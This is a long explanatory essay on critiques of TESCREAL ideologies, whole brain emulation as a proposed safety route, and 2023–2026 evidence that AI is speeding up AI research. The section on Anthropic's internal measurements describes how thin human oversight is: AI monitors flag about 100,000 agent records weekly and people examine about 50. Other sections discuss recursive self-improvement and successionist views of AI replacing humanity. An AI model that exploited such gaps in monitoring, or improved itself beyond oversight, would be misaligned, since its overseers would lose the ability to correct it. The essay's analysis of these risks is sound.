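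Brennan finds little evidence that longtermists have acted on their more alarming thought experiments. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity linked to effective altruism, advises against taking harmful jobs, and effective altruists condemned Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. Torres's best example is Yudkowsky, who proposed an international treaty that would allow military strikes against countries that broke it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan answers that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres, who also wants a moratorium on AI research, would need a way to enforce it. This is a reasonable defence of treaties, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky judged the risk correctly.

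### The case for well-scoped systems

The last step of Gebru and Torres's argument, and the easiest to separate from the rest, is that nobody can list all the tasks to test for a system that is supposed to do anything. A translation program, by contrast, has a definite job, so engineers can decide which languages it should handle, measure its mistakes and tell people when not to rely on it.

Other critics of AGI give similar advice without mentioning eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes six traps that stop researchers from setting worthwhile goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. It recommends setting more specific goals, pursuing a wider variety of goals and methods, and including more people in choosing them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi,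 Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that extreme hopes and fears both weaken AI governance. They also say they take AI's long-term risks seriously.

Gebru and Torres's remedy can appeal to people on both sides of the dispute about ideology. Some people who fear extinction want much the same thing. They would forbid smarter-than-human general AI and have companies build trustworthy tools for particular purposes.

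It is less helpful for general-purpose models that companies have already released. A regulator can't test these for every possible use but can test them for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon. Those tests may miss things, and Gebru and Torres are right that passing them wouldn't show that a model is safe in general.

### Longtermism as transhumanism under a new name

Mollie Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" in *Effective Altruism* (2023), a working paper from the University of Antwerp. Gleiberman says that longtermism repeats an agenda that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others were promoting by the early 2000s.

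In her account, by the late 1990s the Extropians' hostility to government embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics to take them seriously. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised the movement to give up its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to everyone.

Transhumanists also began to present their projects as charity. In the same year, the Singularity Institute asked donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for a cure for ageing, argued that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young, so curing ageing would save more lives than anything else. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" then gave donors a reason to put preventing extinction first.

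According to Gleiberman, effective altruists adopted this reasoning and attracted newcomers with uncontroversial causes such as malaria nets. Once people had agreed to help strangers in distant countries, effective altruists asked them to help people in the far future by working on AI. She thinks warnings about AI serve the same purpose. By admitting that a technology is dangerous, its supporters protect themselves from criticism and make its arrival seem inevitable. Gleiberman calls this "inoculation".

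The quotations are good evidence that transhumanists were arguing like effective altruists years before effective altruism had a name. They don't show that transhumanism was the movement's only source, since the philosopher Peter Singer made a famous case for helping distant strangers in 1972. They are also weak evidence that the movement was a disguise for transhumanism, because Hughes was giving public advice about transhumanism's reputation and did not propose a charity movement as cover.

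If enthusiasm for AI and alarm about it are both signs of transhumanism, hardly anything a person says about AI could count against the theory of inoculation. Gleiberman would have a stronger case if she could cite private plans in which leaders of the movement described the work on poverty as a lure. Brennan's description of effective altruists suggests that their concern about poverty is sincere, since some of them work on preventing pandemics and still give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

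### Becker's *More Everything Forever*

The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, brought many of these criticisms to a wider audience in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes technology billionaires' hopes for trillions of people in space, endless life and superintelligent servants as an ideology of technological salvation. He argues that there is no good evidence that such a future will come, and that fear of a rogue AI distracts from real problems such as climate change.

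Unlike Geraci, Becker attacks the predictions on scientific grounds. He explains why Mars would be a terrible place to live and why exponential growth always runs into limits. Such arguments could show a prediction to be wrong, though they don't all bear on AI safety. If people can never settle other planets, Bostrom's estimates of future lives are far too high, but a machine with bad goals could still be dangerous on Earth.

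Becker's point about growth matters more, because an intelligence explosion would also meet limits. Much depends on where those limits are, as with Thorstad's objections. The complaint about climate change depends on the same facts that divide Torres and Brennan, since work on AI risk is a distraction only if the risk is tiny and is otherwise a sensible precaution.

### The evidence for descent, belief and effect

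The evidence that AI safety organisations descend from transhumanism is strong, but the evidence for a link to eugenics is much weaker. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote publicly about what they believed when they founded their institutions. The path from eugenics to AI safety goes through Huxley, whose influence on the modern transhumanists is uncertain, and then through people who were changing their minds about AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that this is "in the eye of the beholder". Lazar has a point, though, because Wiener and Turing both warned about machines taking control before transhumanism was a movement.

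Some AI safety leaders have made statements that are good evidence they hold transhumanist beliefs themselves. Gleiberman quotes Bostrom as saying in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be "a tragedy comparable (on an astronomical scale) to AGI wiping us out". Both men warn about AI but want humanity to have it eventually.

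In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) adopt the TESCREAL label and add evidence about the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent superintelligent machines run a society without work or money, "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". Boucher and McAvan warn against treating the novels as the cause of these men's actions. Admiring a fictional society is also different from wanting to become posthuman.

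There is little evidence about what everyone else in AI safety believes. In the closest survey, of LessWrong readers in 2014, hopes for extreme longevity correlated only weakly with support for MIRI's mission. Brennan points out that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Surveying safety researchers directly about uploading, enhancement and the far future would settle much of the argument over their beliefs.

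People and money from this network have clearly affected AI, but it is harder to say that transhumanist beliefs were the reason. Two of the Open Philanthropy grants that Gleiberman lists have a recognisably transhumanist subject: $2.97 million for a group at MIT that maps brains and about $8.3 million for research on rejuvenation. Both kinds of research also have ordinary medical uses. The foundation gave OpenAI much more, $30 million in 2017, in the name of safety. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which set off a race to build bigger models. Some safety researchers also think OpenAI has done more harm than good, so a person can accept this criticism without blaming transhumanism.

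Another of Gleiberman's examples is Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who received money for AI safety and also co-founded Covariant, a company whose robots replace warehouse workers. This may be a good reason for donors to ask what their grants will produce, but ordinary commercial motives explain the company well enough.

DAIR describes a gift of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute as a "TESCREAL donation". The institute is a charity that campaigns for strict safety rules on AI, so this money went towards restraining the companies that Gebru and Torres criticise.

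The remaining charge is that fear of distant catastrophes takes attention away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Gleiberman borrows an argument from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who says that people move from "if this happens" to "we must prepare for it now", and so take up policymakers' limited time with speculation. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have shown how the AI safety community gets its ideas into public debate, which makes it possible for those ideas to divert attention. But Gleiberman does not measure how much attention regulators gave to bias or privacy before and after they began to worry about extinction, so it remains possible that interest in one kind of harm has increased interest in the other.

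## Brain emulation proposed again as a route to safe AI, 2023–2026

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether emulated people could still make AI safer. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 Roadmap, was one of the two chairs. According to the institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the idea had returned because many people now expected human-level AI much sooner. That made a safer route more urgent but left less time to build one. The organisers thought the strategy could work only if human-level AI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and the hurry did not create new dangers.

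Some speakers were very optimistic. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years and estimated that scanning all the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, would take a year and cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan that assumed advanced AI was about ten years away. Technicians would swell brain tissue in a gel until the synapses were visible under light microscopes, and label their receptors with fluorescent antibodies. Experiments on slices of human brain and on lab-grown tissue would help show how the cells behave, and AI would fill in the missing numbers. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a later online dialogue with Sandberg and the alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart, the organiser called the plan "huge if true" and complained that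 few people had heard of it.

Other speakers gave reasons why a map of the synapses might not be enough. Barry Bentley reported that in the worm *C. elegans*, a synapse joins only about 1% of the pairs of neurons that are active together. Shared inputs could explain some of this, but signals may also travel by chemicals that drift between cells. Renaud Jolivet complained that models leave out glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Thiergart had shortened her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five, which put the organisers' first condition in doubt.

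Participants voted on project proposals, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The top project was a comparison of scanning methods. The prizes could pay for planning but not laboratory work. Foresight held another workshop on the subject in 2024.

### What scientists can map and simulate

One of the speakers, Niccolò Zanichelli, later co-wrote a long review of the science, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They call a model a simulation if it only gives the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style very well. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up,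 whereas an emulation would either remember or know that it had forgotten.

The table gives their account of five animals.

| Animal | Wiring maps | Neurons recorded at once | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About 50% | Basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain with its nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
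| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | Pieces of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Huge networks of simplified neurons, run to test computers |

Mapping has advanced fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to reconstruct. Recording is harder to scale up because it has to be done in a living brain, whereas researchers can slice a dead one as slowly as they like. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons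 at once.

The first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain came out in 2024, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it that year to build a model of the whole brain. In the model, every neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. It left out learning and hormones, so the simulated fly would respond to sugar in the same way whether it was hungry or full.

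BAAIWorm, the most advanced worm simulation, connects its neurons to a simulated body in a simulated environment, and it moves roughly as a worm does. But the strengths of the connections between its neurons never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive and another speaker at the 2023 workshop, seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. The posts got millions of views. The announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

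Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* says the brain model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. When the virtual fly met dust or food, the program activated the matching sensory neurons, and the model calculated which output neurons would fire. Those outputs switched the body's routines on and off.

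The body already contained the routines for walking and grooming. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the wiring therefore acted as a switch for those routines, and that even random signals sent to such a body could produce behaviour that looks like a fly's. The glowing brain activity shown beside the fly came from a separate model of the visual system. Carboncopies promotes brain emulation and is developing its own tests for it, so it has a stake in how people judge such claims. But anyone with the software could check the claim about random signals by sending them to the body and comparing the results.

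Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* shows why lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation. Janelia researchers trained an artificial network on recordings of real flies until it could make a virtual fly walk and fly convincingly, without using a brain map. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* calls for better evidence, such as the pattern of activity a real fly uses to track its heading, and points out that Eon's model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord.

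Eon used real wiring to reproduce some links between what a fly senses and what it does next, but it did not reproduce any individual fly's memories or how the nervous system produces a step. The company was more careful in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), which calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

### What neuroscientists expect

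Neuroscientists disagree about whether a brain scan could capture memories. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues surveyed 312 of them for a 2025 paper in *PLOS ONE*. About 70% agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. But the median respondent saw only about a 40% chance that anyone could, even in theory, extract a memory from a static picture of a brain's structure. The median estimate was about the same for the chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield a working emulation.

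The median dates for a successful emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. These are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist, and neuroscientists may underrate how much AI will help. Still, they are much later than McIntyre's five years.

### Scanning a brain and learning how it changes

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by a LessWrong user called djbinder, examines whether emulations could arrive in time to help with AI and whether they would be worth having. Djbinder divides the work of emulation into scanning a particular brain and learning the rules for how neurons respond and change.

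Scanning is mainly a matter of money and equipment. The author estimates that scanning a human brain with present electron microscopes would take about 190,000 years of microscope time and cost around $100 billion. Swelling the tissue and using faster light microscopes might reduce this to 16,000 years of microscope time, or one year with 16,000 microscopes, at a cost of about $4 billion. The $4 billion estimate is forty times McIntyre's figure and assumes a combination of speed and sharpness that nobody has yet demonstrated.

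The rules are harder to work out, because scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds but not how its connections change over hours and days. Microscopes sharp enough to show the details destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapse change over time. Without the rules for these changes, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and then fail to form new memories. Slightly wrong rules might produce someone who was, in the author's words, "effectively drunk or insane". An emulation meant to work on AI safety for years would need accurate rules.

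Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure what changed. Nobody knows how many of these measurements they would need, but a million might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

The author then supposes that superhuman AI takes over the research, which means emulations would arrive after the AI they were meant to make safe. AI could trace neurons and design experiments very quickly, but cells would still take months to mature. The author allows 3 to 12 months for learning the rules, 2 to 4 for testing the method on mice, and 2 to 4 for scanning a human. These add up to 7 to 20 months, though the memo's summary gives "several years".

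Without such help, they would take much longer. Maximilian Schons, who worked on the 2025 review, wrote in an essay for Asimov Press that the first human emulation might come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He added that he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years.

### The cost of running one emulation

The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which many AI companies use. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost $40,000 an hour. The author thinks an emulation could run up to about five times as fast as a person, which would make each hour of thought cheaper.

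| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost per hour | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost per year, running all the time | $175 million | $350 million | $700 million |
| Cost per hour of thought at five times human speed | $4,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |

An expert who charges $200 an hour would be 40 times cheaper than the central estimate for an emulation running at the highest speed, and 200 times cheaper than for one at normal speed. The speed limit also weakens the old case for using emulations as safety researchers. At five times human speed, the four-year lead that Anna Salamon imagined would give them twenty years of thought instead of four thousand.

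The number of chips depends mostly on memory. The program has to store the state of about 170 trillion synapses, which takes 2 petabytes in the author's central estimate. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would fill 25,000 of them, or roughly 20,000 after generous rounding.

The weakest assumption is the level of detail. The author divides each neuron into five compartments, which requires about 10¹⁹ operations a second before any shortcuts. The 2008 Roadmap used much smaller compartments for its electrical model and estimated 10²². Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so it could require far more computation.

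The central estimate also assumes that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the person. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and if those synapses have to be kept, the estimate doubles to 40,000 chips. Another shortcut is to update a synapse only when a signal reaches it, instead of 10,000 times a second. This should save a lot of computing, but nobody has measured how well it works across thousands of chips.

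Better hardware would lower the cost. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 7,000 of them could store the same emulation, though each costs more to rent. If emulations are decades away, today's prices are a poor guide to what they will cost.

According to a note on the memo, the ideas are the author's own, the author wrote and edited the main text with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude mostly wrote the less polished appendices. One of those appendices contains the detailed working behind the chip count. The main multiplications are correct, but the figures are best treated as rough estimates that may have had little expert checking.

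The author also compares the cost of emulations with that of AI. A language model can write a 2,000-word report for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. But people want emulations because they don't trust the AI, so a cheap AI report is no substitute unless someone can check it. The author replies that researchers can inspect and test a language model more thoroughly than a person, and that even a faithful copy of a good person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. This argument is better than the one about cost, though it depends on how well researchers can inspect the AI.

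### Could partial emulations speed up dangerous AI?

The memo's author thinks emulation research is mostly a poor use of money, but Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks it is dangerous. His *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops a worry discussed at the Singularity Institute's workshop in 2011.

1. A complete human emulation would be very valuable, because it could make itself more intelligent and then help prevent a disaster from AI.
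2. Researchers can't get there in one jump. They will first produce partial emulations, such as a very accurate model of one neuron or a working piece of mouse cortex.
3. A partial emulation good enough to be a real step forward will contain some of what makes brains intelligent.
4. AI developers can take that part, enlarge it, and use machine learning to fill in whatever is missing.
5. The result will be more capable but less human, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to train it to have a person's values.

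He concludes that the research does harm until it is almost finished, and that most projects will stop well before then. Keeping it secret would be difficult because a project this large needs many people, and people change jobs. Avoiding the learning rules would be safer but would produce an emulation that thinks like a human for perhaps thirty seconds, which he considers about as useful as existing language models.

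The memo estimates that $100 million would hardly bring advanced AI forward. Its author guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that the money would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21%, so advanced AI would arrive less than a day sooner for each year that remains, with a high estimate of four days.

These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. The memo's figure is an average for a modest grant, based largely on how little AI has borrowed from neuroscience so far. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI has borrowed little, but thinks this is because brain emulation has not got very far. His conclusion is about a project that comes close to success. The memo's estimate doesn't refute him, because a grant that probably achieves nothing can have a tiny average effect even if success would be dangerous. The estimate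 does suggest that small grants for brain mapping are not an urgent danger.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to Benson-Tilsen, agrees that a project to build full human emulations would be harmful but defends brain mapping. Byrnes thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that a map of the whole brain would add little to the thousands of papers researchers have already published on the cortex. He wants the map in order to study other regions, where a few thousand small groups of neurons seem to produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. Scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all would take centuries at the present rate. Knowing how people come to care about one another might help designers build an AI that cares about people. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the map would help much with this, and warns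 that publishing it would also help anyone who wanted to scale up a mouse's brain.

### Emulation during a pause

The best reply from supporters of emulation came from another reader of Benson-Tilsen's article, who argued that if AI companies are free to continue, they will reach superintelligence anyway, and a few ideas from brain research will make little difference. If governments ban that work, the world will have time for emulation and should fund it. Researchers could start with flies and mice and compare each emulation with the living animal, so ordinary scientists could tell whether they were making progress. It is much harder to tell whether an unfamiliar AI has good values.

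Benson-Tilsen answers that emulation research is itself research on general AI, and would undermine the ban by spreading new learning methods. The supporters' plan therefore requires a ban that can stop AI companies from using what emulation researchers discover, which would be difficult.

The memo's author also thinks emulations would matter most during a pause, but puts the chance that they are useful and governments manage to hold a pause at only 1%. The author assumes that human-level AI already exists by then and that emulations take another twelve months. Spending $100 million beforehand might shorten that by about nine days, which would help only if the pause collapsed during those nine days. The author puts the chance of that at 0.3%, with an upper limit of about 0.9%. If emulations then cut existential risk by ten percentage points, the spending would reduce it by about three in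 a million overall.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, reducing its probability by three in a million would still save 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 a life. The author objects that the money could probably reduce the risk more in other ways. The inputs are such rough guesses that readers shouldn't rely much on either figure.

The supporters imagine an earlier pause, before any AI can do most of the work. The pause would have to last about two decades if Schons is right about the late 2040s, or about a century if the median neuroscientist is right.

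## The intelligence explosion as a working forecast, and the dispute over delay, 2023–2026

AI companies are not planning for a two-decade pause. OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have an AI that can advance AI research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The Extropians had to use invented numbers when they argued in 1998 about machines that improve machines, but by 2026 a leading AI company was trying to measure how far that process had gone.

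### Measuring AI's share of AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale that runs from AL0 to AL5, developed by the research group Epoch AI and described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

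- **AL0.** People work without AI.
- **AL3.** AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4.** AI leads, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5.** AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved.

More than 90% of the work reached at least AL3, but none of it reached AL5.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other records of the company's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. Overly generous ratings could make the 26% figure too high, but they would explain the whole rise since February only if they had become much more generous over that period.

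The share of the work that AI does is also different from the speedup it produces. Suppose AI instantly does 26 days' worth of a 100-day project. The rest still takes 74 days, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. AI can speed up the other tasks too, but even a large gain in speed would not be an intelligence explosion unless it led to further gains.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, according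 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR also said the true figure might be lower, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

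In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. Even if the estimates were accurate, a company whose staff worked 12 times as fast could improve its models only twice as fast, perhaps because people have to wait for experiments to finish. Max More predicted this kind of delay in 1998.

METR's finding is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, as I. J. Good expected. A runaway process would also require the pace to keep rising, which the finding doesn't show. If Anthropic stays at double its old pace, the next four years will bring eight years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles again every year, they will bring 30 years of progress (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030 at the latest, which is about four years away.

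METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less cautious, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. One year of acceleration at one company is a weak basis for either that forecast or the assumption that the acceleration is over.

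The same feedback makes oversight harder. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. In practice, the company relies mostly on AI to monitor them. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week, and people examined about 50.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, had already declared the singularity under way: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building superintelligence, and that this had so far been much less strange than one might expect.

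An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. A traveller falling into a large black hole might notice nothing special when crossing it. Altman seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly", which TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes. He expected the gradual changes to add up to something big over a few decades.

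Altman's vocabulary comes from Vinge and the Extropians, but his forecast is closer to Kurzweil's. Vinge thought people could not see past the singularity, while Altman promised that "we'll all get better stuff". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

Altman was right that progress had felt gradual, but that is weak evidence about the future, because a process that doubles every year also feels gradual at first. By September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called for slower progress, Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier".

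### Why society might change slowly anyway

Even if AI research speeds up a great deal, the rest of the world might not. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. They criticise many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics for assuming that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

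Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the need to protect patients. They also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators could work faster without approving dangerous drugs.

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the argument the year before in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They described a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool used much simpler methods than current AI, so its failure is better evidence of how hard hospital software is to test than of what new models can do.

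In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what AI would be like in 2026. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, his 2021 predictions were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has acknowledged.

Kapoor and colleagues also question the evidence for recursive self-improvement, because most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR raised the same concern about its own index. But AI doesn't have to write good papers on its own to speed up Anthropic's progress, since the company's researchers mostly use Claude as an assistant.

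Slow institutions offer more protection against some changes than others. Hospitals have to wait for regulators, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, and someone making a biological weapon wouldn't wait for permission. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, treats biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Kapoor and colleagues' answer is to make society better at withstanding attacks. That would take time, so their argument is stronger against predictions of a sudden utopia than of a sudden disaster.

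The two camps agree on some precautions. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025) supports independent audits and rules to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored.

### Halting AI and enhancing people

Transhumanists who want to cure ageing and expand human abilities have a strong reason to want superintelligence, because it might do both, but they disagree sharply about when anyone should build it.

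In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing centres it needs and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of people genetically engineered for extraordinary intelligence to help the world through the transition.

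The argument for enhancing human intelligence is that aligning a superintelligence may be too hard for people as they are now. More intelligent people might solve the problem, or at least see sooner that a plan would fail. They would also be safer than a new kind of machine, since they would probably have ordinary human motives and could not copy themselves or think a thousand times faster. Vinge had also preferred enhancement in 1993.

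The ban would have to last at least two decades, because a child conceived in 2027 with genes chosen for high intelligence would not finish university until the late 2040s. Yudkowsky has suggested gene therapy for adults as a faster method but admits that it probably won't work.

Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing brain implants, which Musk hopes will let people merge with AI and keep up with it. This plan differs because it accepts that AI will advance rapidly. An implant would do little to protect its owner from a hostile superintelligence, which might even take control of the implant.

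### Accelerationists and successionists

Accelerationists want AI as soon as possible. Some belong to effective accelerationism, a movement that developed on Twitter and measures a civilisation's progress partly by its energy use. Its most influential figure is Marc Andreessen. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also expects great benefits from AI, thinks the risk of extinction is low. People who agree with him believe that delaying AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, with almost no benefit in return.

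Successionists think AI may replace humanity and that this could be good. Moravec took this view in the 1970s, and the young Yudkowsky came close to it. Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Successionists can accept the warnings about AI and still want to build it.

As with uploads, the value of a future populated by these successors depends largely on whether they would be conscious. Bostrom has compared a world of unconscious machines to a Disneyland without children. Even if the successors were conscious, that would not console someone who cares about the people they replaced.

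### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In "Astronomical Waste" Bostrom counted future lives and concluded that safety mattered far more than speed. In 2026 he counted only people now alive and found that long delays were seldom worthwhile. The change is smaller than it looks, because he had already acknowledged in his 2014 book, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, that someone who cares only about present people has a reason to favour speed.

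Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing the operation is dangerous too. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases average life expectancy when

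(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33%.

The first result shows how odd judging by averages can be. A gamble with a 96% chance of killing everyone passes the test because the survivors, in the few possible worlds that have any, live so long. Most people would refuse it. Bostrom offers this calculation only as a first step. His later models allow for people who value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, and for waiting while researchers make AI safer.

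In those models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and often only months. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He advises moving quickly until they can build it, then being ready to pause briefly before releasing it widely.

A reader commented on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, but that people would quote it as a case for speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only present people as a complete account of ethics, but thinks it's worth working out what that view implies.

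### A year's delay, counting only people now alive

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. The world has roughly eight billion people, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The table compares these numbers for a one-year delay, under different assumptions about how many of the year's deaths an earlier superintelligence would have prevented.

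| Fall in extinction risk from the delay | Lives saved on average | Net result if AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths | Net result if it would have prevented half | Net result if it would have prevented none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 54 million lost | 23 million lost | 8 million saved |
| 0.5 points | 40 million | 22 million lost | 9 million saved | 40 million saved |
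| 1 point | 80 million | 18 million saved | 49 million saved | 80 million saved |
| 5 points | 400 million | 338 million saved | 369 million saved | 400 million saved |

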